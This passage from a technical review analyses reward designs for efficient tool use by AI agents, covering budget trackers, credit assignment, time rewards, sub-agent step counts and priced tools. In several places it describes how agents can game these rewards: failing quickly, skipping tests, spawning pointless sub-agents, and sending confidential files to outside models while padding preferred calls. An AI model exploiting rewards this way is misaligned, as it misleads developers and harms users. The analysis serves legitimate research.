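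Google's Budget Tracker, described in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the model more help. It adds a note after every tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The opening instructions also recommend a strategy based on the remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Below 30%, it should send one focused query, and below 10% it should make a call only if absolutely essential.

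They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions.

| Limit per tool | Budget Tracker | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, using 40.4% fewer searches at 31.3% lower cost. Lowering the ordinary agent's limit to 10 without adding the tracker saved even more but reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. Adding the tracker at that limit restored the lost accuracy, but made the agent search more and spend 31% more.

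The other tests follow the same pattern. On 500 software-repair tasks with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.4% with the tracker and 36.8% without it, using about the same number of calls. Costs are reported for six pairs of runs with equal limits across the three benchmarks, and the tracker raised both success and cost in all six. The saving comes from the hard limit, and the tracker helps the agent work within it.

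It is unclear how much of that help comes from knowing the numbers. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) compared budget messages with a placebo in agents that repair short programs. Enforcing a token budget changed how many programs were repaired, but telling the agents about the budget had no more effect than adding a sentence to the prompt. The experiment covered small tasks with at most four attempts under a cap, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on long searches. Budget Tracker also includes advice on strategy, which may account for part of its gains.

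Other studies find that models handle stated budgets badly. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models a total budget and a price per call. Most made fewer calls as the price rose, but they routinely overspent and were poor at picking the questions where a search would help most. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 bought an expensive research tool on at most 2.6% of the tasks that required it, even when the budget covered the cost. With its loosest budget, Gemini bought the tool on 19.4% of tasks where cheap evidence was enough.

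Telling a model to use fewer tools can be just as indiscriminate. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. For each call saved per task, Qwen3-4B lost about 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B lost almost no accuracy even on hard tasks, so not every model has this weakness.

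The models' internal activations also contained better information about when a tool was needed than their behaviour suggested. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, and it usually predicted correctly whether a task needed a tool. They used its prediction to write the opening sentence of the model's reply, such as a statement that the model could solve the problem directly. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, without changing the model's weights.

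Models are worse at noticing that a run is failing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five leading models at successive points in a task and asked how much more budget they needed, or whether success was now impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. On runs that later failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

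Although these warnings came late, stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered success by 1.6 to 4.2 points. CARE-PO's largest saving at 9B came from the same kind of run, so a developer who can't retrain a model might get part of that saving from a stopping rule.

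## Tool use that shrinks because of how credit is assigned

Tool use can fall during training even when the reward ignores tool calls. So when a model trained with a penalty on calls stops making them, the penalty is the obvious explanation but not the only possible one.

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that can zoom in on parts of an image, on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. They based the reward only on the final answer, and left out rollouts that ran past the turn limit so that long attempts wouldn't count as failures. The share of rollouts that used the zoom tool still fell from about 20% to 2% within 80 training steps, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%.

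The final model lost little by not zooming. When Kim and colleagues rewarded correct answers that used the tool, every rollout came to use it, but accuracy was only slightly higher, at 59.9%. Having the tool during training still seemed to matter. With an extra term that kept the model's output varied, accuracy reached 62.9% even though tool use fell to 3%, compared with 57.8% when the model could never zoom. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favours rollouts without tools because they are shorter, but they haven't established this.

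### A reward that ignores calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers a more specific explanation of why tool use shrinks. Its reward didn't penalize tool calls either. A rollout received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt even told the model to run code at least once before answering.

In the main run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B for 500 steps on math problems with a Python tool. Accuracy peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and then fell to 26.6%, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The share of rollouts with at least one tool call rose from 67.8% over the first 200 steps to 72.1% over the rest, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%.

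Tool use did nearly vanish in another run, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an earlier method called ReTool. Only 1.5% of its rollouts over the first 100 steps contained a tool call, again with no penalty. But the detailed measurements of credit come from the 3B run, so they don't directly explain why the ReTool model rarely used its tool.

### How failed attempts count against calls

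The training algorithm gives every token in a rollout the same group-relative advantage. A call that works is therefore discouraged if the model later makes a mistake and gets the answer wrong. Whether training favours tool text overall depends on how much of it appears in correct and wrong rollouts.

Suppose a group has two rollouts. The correct one makes one tool call before answering, and the wrong one makes three. Each call takes 100 tokens. Ordinary GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of +1 and −1, so the advantages summed over the tool-call tokens come to 100 × 1 − 300 × 1 = −200.

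The study used a variant that counts a rollout's reward once per turn, where a turn is a stretch of text the model writes between tool results. Two of the six turns belong to the correct rollout, so the mean reward is 1/3 and the advantages change to +1.41 for those two turns and −0.71 for the other four.

| | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2 | 4 |
| Tool-call tokens | 100 | 300 |
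| All tokens written | 400 | 1,200 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 50 | 75 |
| Advantage | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Advantage × tool-call tokens | +141 | −212 |

The sum is still negative, at −71. In general,

tool credit = (*M*σ / *N*) × (tool tokens per turn in correct rollouts − tool tokens per turn in wrong rollouts),

where *M* is the number of turns, *N* is the number of tokens and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards across turns. Here it equals 6 × 0.471 × (50 − 75) / 1,600 = −0.044. Only the difference in brackets can make the credit negative, so this can happen even when most rollouts are correct.

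Rollout length strongly affects the credit that tool text receives. Training averages over all tokens, so the wrong rollout, which is three times as long as the correct one, has three times the weight. Tool text makes up a quarter of each. If both rollouts had equal weight, the same answers and rewards would give tool text a credit of (0.25 × 1.41 − 0.25 × 0.71) / 2 = +0.09.

### The measured gap

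In the 3B run, correct rollouts used an average of 24 fewer tool tokens per turn than wrong ones over steps 1–200, and 122 fewer over steps 201–500. At first, both kinds of rollout made about 1.13 calls, so the gap came from longer calls in the wrong rollouts. Later, wrong rollouts averaged 2.03 calls and correct ones 1.16.

Retries help explain the change. At step 500, the model called the tool again in the next turn 89% of the time if its first call had failed and 12% if it had worked. It wrote a median of another 2,048 tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. If the final answer is wrong, even a retry that fixes the code gets a negative advantage.

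Tool credit was negative in 80.8% of the 500 training batches. When the researchers recalculated it with equal weight for each rollout, it was negative in only 8.2%. The recalculation used recorded batches, so it doesn't show that training with equal weights would have prevented the decline in tool use.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A model whose code fails more often will retry more, which widens the gap regardless of what made the code worse. Negative credit also doesn't reliably predict fewer calls, since the model kept calling its tool throughout. The credit sums the pressure on all tool text, and a model can respond by changing what it writes in a call instead of calling less often.

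### Correcting the credit (TACA)

The researchers' remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), makes three changes:

- Advantage Projection averages the advantage over all tool-call tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it raises them all equally until the average is zero. In the example, it adds 0.18, so the correct rollout's call gets +1.59 and the wrong rollout's calls get −0.53.
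- Decision Contrast compares the average reward of rollouts that used tools with that of rollouts that didn't, on the same question. It then adjusts the tokens that begin a call or a direct answer.
- Supervised Replay saves calls from correct rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of math problems.

| Model | Without TACA | With TACA |
|---|---|---|
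| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6% | 15.2% |

The 1.5B model's success rate on simulated online shopping also rose, from 56.8% to 67.2%. During the first 100 steps of math training, 75.8% of its rollouts used the tool. Its training accuracy over those steps was about the same as ReTool's (48.1% versus 49.2%), but it scored higher on the test problems (33.2% versus 28.6%).

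Removing any one of the three parts lowered the 1.5B model's average by about three points, so correcting the credit seems to help accuracy. Its effect on tool use is less clear, because Supervised Replay directly teaches the model to write calls and the researchers report only accuracy for the versions with a part removed. They also trained with a single random seed. Advantage Projection can raise the credit for calls but never lower it, which is a drawback for a developer who wants fewer calls. Only Decision Contrast can discourage calls that add nothing.

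*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes another failure that can occur without a penalty. Reinforcement learning can make a model produce too many control tokens, which disrupts the structure of its tool calls. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training was more stable than combining them in the same step.

### When every tool scores below a direct answer

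A charge can suppress tools in a simpler way. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, trained an agent to answer questions about live video. It sees the four latest frames and can answer at once, zoom in, recall an earlier scene or wait for more frames. The reward subtracts a cost for the visual tokens used. Li and colleagues prove that, with no other reward for using tools, every tool scores below answering directly on average if

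largest accuracy gain from any tool < λ*C* / (1 + η).

Here λ is the weight on the cost, *C* is the cost of the cheapest tool on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1, so turning a wrong answer into a correct one is worth 1 + η.

With their settings of λ = 0.03 and η = 0.5, a tool at full cost has to raise accuracy by more than 0.03 / 1.5 = 2 percentage points. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time when it answers directly, which earns it 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40 on average. If a tool raises its accuracy to 61%, the average reward is 0.415 − 0.03 = 0.385, so training discourages using the tool. If the tool raises accuracy to 63%, the average reward is 0.445 − 0.03 = 0.415, so the tool is worth using.

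Two points is a low threshold, but many training questions don't need a tool at all. Four blurry frames are often enough to guess a multiple-choice answer, and on those questions even a tiny penalty for using the tool favours guessing. The model may then also guess on questions where it needs a closer look.

To counter this, Li and colleagues added a reward for evidence that makes the correct answer more likely according to a fixed reference model. Qwen3-VL-8B zoomed in on 25.6% of questions before training, 25.8% after training with this reward and 15.1% after training without it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B zoomed in on 0.06% of questions before training, 12.3% after training with the reward and none after training without it. That drop to zero was only 0.06 percentage points, though Li and colleagues call it a collapse. Training included the cost both with and without the reward, so the comparison doesn't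 show how much the cost itself reduced tool use.

The inequality compares average rewards, and Li and colleagues don't divide advantages by the standard deviation. When training does divide by it, a penalty can suppress even tools that satisfy the inequality. In Translate-R1, for example, translating multiple-choice questions from low-resource languages raised the average reward by more than the flat penalty, yet the model almost stopped translating them.

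Lowering the charge can fix the problem that the inequality describes. With no charge, any tool that improves accuracy scores higher than a direct answer. But lowering the charge doesn't prevent negative tool credit, which arises from the tool text in failed rollouts. Tool use can receive negative credit even when every rollout in a group uses a tool and there is no direct answer to compare with, as in the two-rollout example.

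### What a run without a penalty can show

To measure a penalty's effect, a developer needs a second training run with the same starting model, data, prompt, call limit and algorithm, but no penalty. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one isn't enough. If Kim and colleagues had added a penalty and tool use had fallen from 20% to 1%, the penalty would seem to have caused the whole 19-point drop, even though tool use fell by 18 points without one.

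Comparing a trained model only with the untrained one can also hide a penalty's effect. In Translate-R1, the ungated group-relative penalty sharply reduced translator calls on low-resource math compared with training without a penalty, but the model still made more calls than the untrained model. The effect also depended on the task. According to Jayarao and colleagues, adding this penalty cut tool use from 94.6% to 61.0% on low-resource summaries, but only from 52.2% to 50.8% on translation tasks.

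To explain why tool use changes in a control run, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compares ordinary outcome-only training with two variants on the same training budget, one without tool access and one with a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. Training without tools made Qwen2.5-VL much less likely to call them in later tests, whether or not it could answer the question without them. A model can therefore come to use tools less simply because it didn't use them during training.

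Several of the reported reductions in tool calls were measured against a control. Fang and Sun trained their method and ToRL, which doesn't penalize tool calls, with the same limit of one call. Their method made 44.4% fewer calls on AIME 2024 and scored 6.6 points higher, a difference of two questions. Wang and colleagues also compared OTC-PO with methods that don't penalize calls, but in the search experiments they changed the prompt too. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) rewards a vision model for gathering only the evidence it needs. The run rewarded only for correct answers had 3,859 training examples, while the full method had 7,774, and the researchers describe that run as a diagnostic rather than a matched comparison.

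The main results for CARE-PO don't include a control trained without a penalty for tool calls. Ye and colleagues compare it with the untrained model, a budget stated in the prompt and two other methods that also reward efficiency. The reported cut in calls therefore combines the effect of the penalty with any effect reinforcement learning would have had without it. The same control is missing for the collapse of the 27B model under OTC-PO. The penalty is a likely cause, but only a run without it, at the same size and learning rate, could show whether the model would have kept using its tools.

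## Rewarding shorter completion time (MiniMax M2)

Most of the rewards described so far depend on how many tool calls an agent makes. But a user waiting for an answer cares about how long it takes, and two agents that make the same calls can take very different amounts of time. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, therefore rewarded fast completion when it trained its M2 models, designed to work as agents.

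In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on these models, the reward for speed is

speed reward = *h*(completion time / reference time),

where *h* is a function that decreases as the ratio grows. Completion time is the elapsed time of the whole rollout. As MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post about the company's training software, explains, this includes the time the model spends writing, the time its tools take and the time it waits for sub-agents, which are other agents it gives parts of the task to. The total reward is

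α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward.

The process reward covers the agent's behaviour during the task, for example by penalising it for mixing languages or writing malformed tool calls. The performance reward depends on how well the agent did the task. MiniMax doesn't publish the weights α and β, the shape of *h* or how it sets the reference time.

### Calls made in parallel

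Many models can request several tool calls in one reply, and the software runs them at the same time. This works when no call needs another's result.

Suppose an agent needs three independent searches that take ten seconds each. Running them one after another takes 30 seconds, but running them in parallel takes about ten. Parallel calls also require fewer replies from the model. *W&D* (2026), a study of parallel calls in research agents, notes that the model reasons once before the whole batch instead of once before each call. The table assumes that each reply takes five seconds, that the initial prompt has 5,000 tokens, and that each call and its result add 2,000 tokens.

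| | One after another | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 3 |
| Replies by the model | 4 | 2 |
| Input tokens | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Waiting for searches | 30 s | 10 s |
| Total time | 50 s | 20 s |

A reward based on the number of calls is the same for both runs. HDPO's economy reward, for example, is 0.25 if the answers are correct. With *h*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *x*) as an illustrative function for the time reward and a reference time of 50 seconds, the slower run earns 0.50 and the faster one 0.71, before weighting by β. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* adds that token counts can also miss the difference, because two runs may use similar numbers of tokens while only one makes all its calls one after another.

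Agents sometimes have little to run in parallel. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, found that only 15–25% of tool calls on GAIA and SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems, could run alongside the call before them. Tools took up 19% of the running time on GAIA. If all those calls took equally long, overlapping a quarter of them would cut the total running time by about 5%, plus any time the model saved by writing fewer replies. A large reduction would probably also require fewer calls, shorter reasoning or faster servers.

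### From M2.1 to M2.5

In its announcement of M2.5, MiniMax compared the model with its predecessor, M2.1, on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| Average per task | M2.1 | M2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3.72 million | 3.52 million | −5% |
| Running time | 31.3 min | 22.8 min | −27% |
| Tokens per minute | 119,000 | 154,000 | +30% |

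M2.5's time per task fell by 27%. MiniMax calls this a 37% speed improvement, meaning that M2.5 completes 37% more tasks in the same time.

Using fewer tokens explains little of the time saved. At M2.1's rate of tokens per minute, the 5% reduction would account for about 1.7 of the 8.5 minutes. The rest came from processing more tokens per minute. Parallel calls would have that effect, and MiniMax gives them some of the credit, but faster servers would too. MiniMax also credits generation speed, and says it serves M2.5 at 100 tokens per second, nearly twice the speed of other leading models.

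The announcement doesn't give either model's generation speed in this test, and faster generation could explain much of the difference in completion time. If a model writes 50,000 tokens per task, raising its speed from 50 to 100 tokens per second saves 8.3 minutes, almost the whole difference between M2.1 and M2.5.

M2.5 also used about 20% fewer rounds than M2.1 on three sets of search tasks, with better results. A round can contain several calls, so the model may have made fewer searches or put more of them in each round.

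MiniMax's technical report doesn't include a control run with β set to zero, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the time reward. It does test several other design choices separately, including the type of attention and whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning between tool calls. The figures show that M2.5 finished sooner than M2.1, but the time reward is only one possible reason.

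### Noise and the reference time

Elapsed time depends on things the model doesn't control, such as how busy a search engine is. On BrowseComp, *SPORK* measured a median tool time of 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% of calls took 70 seconds or more.

Two rollouts might each make one search and spend 40 seconds on everything else, but one search takes 1.19 seconds and the other takes 70. With a reference time of 60 seconds and the same illustrative *h*, the rollouts earn 0.59 and 0.35, although the model did the same thing in both. Halving a 60-second run would raise its reward by less than this difference, from 0.50 to 0.67.

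Random delays average out over many rollouts, but they increase the number of rollouts the model needs to learn. If a tool is consistently slow on the training servers but fast on the ones that customers use, the difference doesn't average out, and the model learns to avoid a tool that would be fast for customers.

A reference time based on other rollouts of the same task, run at the same time, would largely cancel delays that affect them all, while one recorded months earlier would not. The reference also changes how much the model gains by speeding up. Cutting a run from 60 seconds to 30 raises the speed reward by 0.08 if the reference is 6 seconds, by 0.17 if it is 60, and by 0.04 if it is 600. A developer who sets one reference for both quick and slow tasks would therefore put very different amounts of pressure on the model to speed up in each.

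### Saving time by giving up or checking less

MiniMax adds the speed reward to the performance reward, and under its published formula an agent can earn the speed reward without succeeding at the task. Like an additive penalty on tool calls, this can reward an agent for failing quickly.

Suppose failure scores zero for performance, success scores 1, β is 0.2 and the reference time is ten minutes. An agent that gives up after 30 seconds earns 0.19 for speed. An agent that works for ten minutes earns 0.10 for speed, plus 1 if it succeeds. Working for ten minutes therefore earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 9% of the time. With β at 1, the threshold rises to 45%. Multiplying the two rewards, as OTC-PO does with its efficiency factor, would give failed attempts zero reward regardless of speed.

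Unlike GRPO, MiniMax's formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small β still has only a small effect when every rollout fails.

An agent can also save time by checking its work less. If running a program's tests lengthens a rollout from five minutes to ten, the reward falls by 0.03 at β = 0.2. The agent would learn to run the tests only if they raised its chance of success by more than about three percentage points. That trade may be reasonable for a user in a hurry but poor for software that has to be reliable.

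Training can favour quick work even without a time reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained agents to write programs for data-science competitions, where good solutions can take a long time to run. Slow programs often hit a time limit, so the training data favoured fast ones, and the agents ended up writing only solutions that took almost no time to run.

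The order in which rollouts finish can cause a similar bias. MiniMax's rollouts last from seconds to hours, and a training program that used whichever finished first would fill its early batches with short, easy tasks. MiniMax limits this by letting the program choose only from the oldest part of the queue (the oldest 30%, for example), so it has to wait for slow rollouts before moving on.

M2.7, a later model in the series, can still improve its results over a long run. It steadily won more medals during 24 hours of repeated attempts at data-science competitions. But the surrounding software kept prompting it to continue, so this doesn't show whether the model would have kept working without those prompts.

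### Extra work that takes no extra time

Rewarding shorter completion time hardly discourages useless calls if they run in parallel with useful ones. An agent that needs one search can make ten at once and wait only for the slowest. The other nine still cost money, and their results make the prompt longer for the rest of the run.

Slow calls do create a small deterrent to large batches. If each call has a 5% chance of taking 70 seconds or more, as on BrowseComp, and the delays are independent, a batch of three calls has a 14% chance of including at least one call this slow, and a batch of ten has a 40% chance. This deterrent would mostly disappear with tools that have more predictable response times.

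It is also hard for the model to learn which call caused a delay. In MiniMax's formula, a reward at the end of a rollout counts towards every earlier step, so a two-second search gets the same blame as the ten-second one beside it. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a correction based on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to happen in sequence. It multiplies the time penalty for each operation by

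length of the longest path through the operation / total time.

If three parallel calls take ten, nine and two seconds and nothing else happens, their weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. The correction concentrates the penalty on the calls that delay the answer. It also further reduces the penalty for short, useless calls, so a developer who wants to discourage those would need a separate penalty.

Developers can also avoid the noise of clock time by measuring the critical path in tokens. *Parason* (2026), a method for training models to reason in parallel branches, counts the tokens along the longest path. This count doesn't depend on server load, but it wouldn't include time spent waiting for a slow tool.

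*Parason* also rewards the model for shortening this path relative to all the text it writes. A model could improve that ratio by adding useless branches, which increase the total without lengthening the longest path. A cap on this part of the reward limits how much the model could gain by doing this.

### Counting the longest branch (Kimi K2.5)

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, applied the same idea to agents that divide a task among sub-agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a main agent that decides when to create sub-agents and what to assign them. Training updates only the main agent, while the sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot separated them because the final result is weak evidence of how well each sub-agent worked, since a sub-agent can make a mistake in a run that succeeds or do good work in one that fails.

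Moonshot divides a run into stages. In each stage, the main agent acts and may start a group of sub-agents that work in parallel. The length of the run in critical steps is

sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent).

Suppose the main agent takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 8, 6 and 4 steps, and one more step to combine their results. The run has 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 critical steps and 20 steps in total. Giving each sub-agent six steps of work instead would reduce the critical steps to eight without changing the total. Adding ten more sub-agents that need eight steps each to the original run would raise the total to 100 but leave the critical steps at ten.

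Moonshot limits the number of critical steps instead of rewarding speed. It trains on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many sources or documents, so dividing the work helps the agent succeed. An agent that fails quickly gains nothing from using few steps. A step counts the same whether it takes one second or 70, so the measure avoids the noise of elapsed time but also ignores how slow the tools are.

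The reward has three parts:

λ₁ × parallel reward + λ₂ × finish reward + performance reward.

The parallel reward encourages the main agent to create sub-agents. Without it, the agent may do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But an agent can exploit this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish reward discourages this because it increases with the share of sub-agents that complete their assignments.

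An agent could still earn both rewards by giving sub-agents trivial tasks. As a second safeguard, Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on performance. This removes the reward for creating pointless sub-agents but doesn't penalize it. An agent that learned to create too many early in training would have little reason to stop, unless their results made its answers worse.

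The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the parallel reward as a reward for real speedup over working in sequence, whereas Moonshot's own report defines it as a reward for creating sub-agents. A reward for speedup would be harder to exploit. According to the survey, Moonshot has published too little about its data and experiments for others to reproduce the method.

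Moonshot protects accuracy differently when it trains its models to write less. Its method, Toggle, alternates between periods with and without a token budget. During the budget periods, a correct answer that exceeds the budget gets no reward, but only if the model's average accuracy on that problem is already above a threshold. On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, this cut output tokens by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance. A developer could apply the same condition to a time reward, so that the agent learns to do a task accurately before it learns to do it quickly.

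On WideSearch, a set of tasks that require collecting many facts, Kimi K2.5 reached an F1 score of 30% three times as fast with sub-agents as without them, and 70% about 4.5 times as fast. Its final score also rose, from 72.7% to 79.0%.

On BrowseComp, accuracy rose from 60.6% for a single agent to 78.4% with sub-agents. Some of this gain came from giving each sub-agent its own short history, which keeps any one prompt from filling up. A single agent that discarded its history whenever it grew too long reached 74.9%, 3.5 points below the result with sub-agents. These tests compare ways of running the trained model, so they don't show how much the parallel and finish rewards contributed.

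The amount of extra work could be large. On BrowseComp, each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps, and according to Kimi's announcement, the model can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps in one task. Ten sub-agents each taking 100 steps in parallel would do 1,000 steps of work but add only 100 critical steps. Moonshot reports time and accuracy for these comparisons but not total tokens or cost, so it is unclear how much computation the faster answers required.

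## Charging different prices for different tools (ToolOrchestra)

A reward for speed doesn't measure how much money the agent spends. Counting calls doesn't measure spending accurately either when tools differ in price, because a web search and a question to a leading language model each count as one call.

NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra method penalizes a model for both the money and the time it uses. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used it to train Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model that mainly delegates work. Its tools include web search, a local document search, a code interpreter and other language models, from small math specialists to GPT-5.

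Asking a model to economize had not worked well. Su and colleagues gave two models, without further training, the same four language models as tools and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. On 300 hard questions, Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 chose either itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98%.

### The reward

ToolOrchestra records whether each rollout was correct, what it cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. It converts the tokens that each model reads and writes into dollars using providers' price lists. Cost and time enter as negative numbers, so higher is always better. The method then rescales each quantity within the group of rollouts on the same task:

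rescaled value = (value − lowest in group) / (highest in group − lowest in group).

The cheapest rollout therefore gets 1 for money and the most expensive gets 0. A quantity that is the same in every rollout counts as zero. The reward for a correct answer is a weighted sum of the rescaled values:

*w*₁ × correctness + *w*₂ × money + *w*₃ × time + (a weight for each tool × calls to that tool).

A wrong answer gets a reward of zero. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and represent a user's preferences, which the prompt also states in words. GRPO computes advantages from the rewards as usual, except that training skips groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1.

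### A cheap search or an expensive expert

Suppose a user weights correctness at 1 and money and time at 0.5 each, with no preference among tools. A search costs 1 cent and takes 10 seconds, while asking an expert model costs 10 cents and takes 40 seconds. One rollout searches, one asks the expert and one does both. All three answer an easy question correctly, but the one that only searches gets a hard one wrong.

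| Rollout | Easy question: reward | Easy question: advantage | Hard question: reward | Hard question: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (1¢, 10 s) | 1.00 | +1.40 | 0 | −1.40 |
| Expert (10¢, 40 s) | 0.18 | −0.50 | 1.18 | +0.87 |
| Both (11¢, 50 s) | 0.00 | −0.90 | 1.00 | +0.53 |

Training makes the model more likely to use the search on the easy question and the expert on the hard one. On the easy question, OTC-PO would give the first two rollouts the same reward because each made one call.

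The rescaling discards the size of a saving, though. If a group contains only two levels of cost, the cheaper rollouts get 1 and the others get 0, whether the difference is ten cents or a hundredth of a cent. Doubling every price doesn't change these scores. One very expensive rollout can also shrink the differences between the rest. If a fourth rollout made a dollar's worth of calls, the gap in the money part of the reward between the search and the expert would shrink from 0.45 to about 0.05.

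Prices don't solve the problem of lucky guesses either. A correct guess made without a tool is usually the cheapest and fastest rollout in its group, so training favours it over correct answers obtained by calling the expert. The ungated penalties in Translate-R1 had the same effect.

The tool weights create a different problem, because they reward making more calls to a preferred tool. Once an answer is correct, searching the local documents five more times can raise the reward if the user prefers local search. Su and colleagues give the example of an employee with confidential files who wants to avoid outside services. This user's weights are 1 for local search and for two models that the company can host, and 0 for everything else, including correctness. A rollout can send the files to an outside model without lowering its reward, as long as it also makes plenty of local calls. Penalizing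 the outside call would take a negative weight, which the formula doesn't allow.

### Accuracy, cost and time

Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. In the table, "basic tools" means search, code and the functions a task provides, while "all tools" adds the other language models. Cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES.

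| Model in charge | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B | All | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 min |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | All | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | All | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5¢ | 25.6 min |
| GPT-5 | All | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 min |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 min |

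Orchestrator scored two to three points higher on each benchmark than GPT-5 with basic tools, and cost less than a third as much on HLE and FRAMES. The comparison with Qwen3-8B is more informative, because Orchestrator started from that model and both had the same tools. Training raised accuracy by 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds.

Most of that saving came from choosing different tools. Averaged over the three benchmarks, total calls fell by about a third, from 12.0 to 8.2 per task, but calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 to 1.6. Local searches rose from 0.8 to 1.8. A flat penalty per call would have discouraged those extra searches as much as the calls to GPT-5.

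It is harder to tell how much the money and time terms contributed. Su and colleagues don't report a run trained for correctness alone, and a model that learns to solve tasks in fewer attempts will also spend less.

GPT-5 did much worse with all tools than with basic ones, apparently because it passed too much work to GPT-5-mini. Newer models may handle a choice of models better without training. *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a problem to a solver model as many times as seemed worthwhile and then combine the answers. When it could also choose among several solver models, its accuracy on a checked version of HLE rose from 56% to 60%. This shows that a prompted model can use such a choice to improve its answers, which is easier than using it to save money.

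### Unfamiliar tools and prices

During training, ToolOrchestra gives the model a random subset of its tools for each task and varies their prices, using the price lists of ten providers. This is meant to teach the model to weigh the tools it has available instead of memorizing that one tool is good value.

To test this, Su and colleagues replaced the language models among Orchestrator's tools with ones it had never used, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Orchestrator still had the highest accuracy on every benchmark, with 22.0% on HLE, 73.8% on FRAMES and 48.8% on τ²-Bench. The best scores among the untrained models were 17.8%, 63.5% and 44.8%.

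The saving held up less well with unfamiliar tools. Orchestrator's cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents per question, only 8% below the 37.9 cents spent by Qwen3-8B, the untrained model it started from. Some of the increase must come from the new models' prices, since costs rose for every other model in the test too. But Orchestrator lost most of its cost advantage over Qwen3-8B, so what it learned about using models well seems to have transferred better than what it learned about using them cheaply.

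ToolOrchestra also reports a separate test that kept the original tools but used the prices of DeepInfra, a provider whose price list was not used in training. Orchestrator's accuracy barely changed, and its cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. Costs fell by less than 10% for each untrained model. Orchestrator may have shifted its calls towards tools that had become cheaper, or it may already have been using them. The published results don't show how often it called each tool at the new prices. A stricter test would reverse the order of the prices, making GPT-5 cheap and a small model expensive, and check whether Orchestrator changed its calls to match.

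### Charging actual dollars (xRouter)

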